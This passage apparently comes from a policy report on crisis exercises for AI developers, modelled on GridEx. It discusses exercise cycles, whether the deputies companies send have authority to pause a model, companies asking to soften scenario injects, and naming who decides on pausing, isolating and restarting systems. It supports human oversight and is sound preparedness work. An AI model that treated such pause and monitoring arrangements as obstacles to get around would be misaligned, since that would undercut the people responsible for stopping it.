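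This leaves about ten months between the report and the count. That is enough time to change a rule about who may stop a model, but perhaps not to rebuild a monitoring system. Between exercises, the random night calls to emergency numbers can continue, and the control team can send out a single two-hour inject after a serious real incident, while people still remember what surprised them.

After three years, the organiser should review the schedule. If companies keep meeting the targets and new models bring no new problems, a two-year cycle would free their staff for other work. If each exercise is out of date by the time its report appears, they need shorter, more frequent exercises.

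### Signs that the exercise is failing

If the guest list for the third day shows that five of the eight developers are sending a head of public policy instead of the chief executive, the facilitator can expect to hear many promises to raise the matter later. Sending a deputy isn't always a problem, because the chief executive could be on a plane during a real incident, but the deputy needs the authority to order a pause without calling anyone. The organiser can ask each company to confirm this authority in writing and publish how many did.

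Companies may also ask for changes that soften the scenario. Each request will sound reasonable, such as moving the 01:30 inject to the afternoon because the night team is short-staffed, but the inject is partly meant to reveal that shortage. The control team should record every change companies request and whether it would make the exercise easier or harder. If nearly all the requests would make it easier and the team accepts most of them, good results in the next exercise will be very weak evidence that the companies are prepared.

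Repeated recommendations are harder to interpret, as they are in GridEx, but the fixed injects help. If the developer that takes Larkmoor's part in the next exercise also emails an inbox that nobody reads, the developers haven't learned the lesson. If it reaches the victim in 40 minutes but then struggles with a new problem, the old recommendation has worked and the exercise has become harder.

The last sign is a recommendation without a named owner. According to Texas RE, Jesse Sythe's job at the E-ISAC includes following up on GridEx's action items and recommendations, but he can't order a utility to act. An AI exercise would need someone in a similar role, plus an owner inside each company with the authority to make the recommended changes.

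After the July attack, OpenAI said it would clarify who decides on pausing an activity, isolating systems, warning affected parties and approving a restart. Before the exercise, each developer could give the control team a list naming the person responsible for each of these decisions and a substitute. Observers would note who actually made them. If the person listed waited for someone else to decide, the company would need to change either the list or that person's authority.
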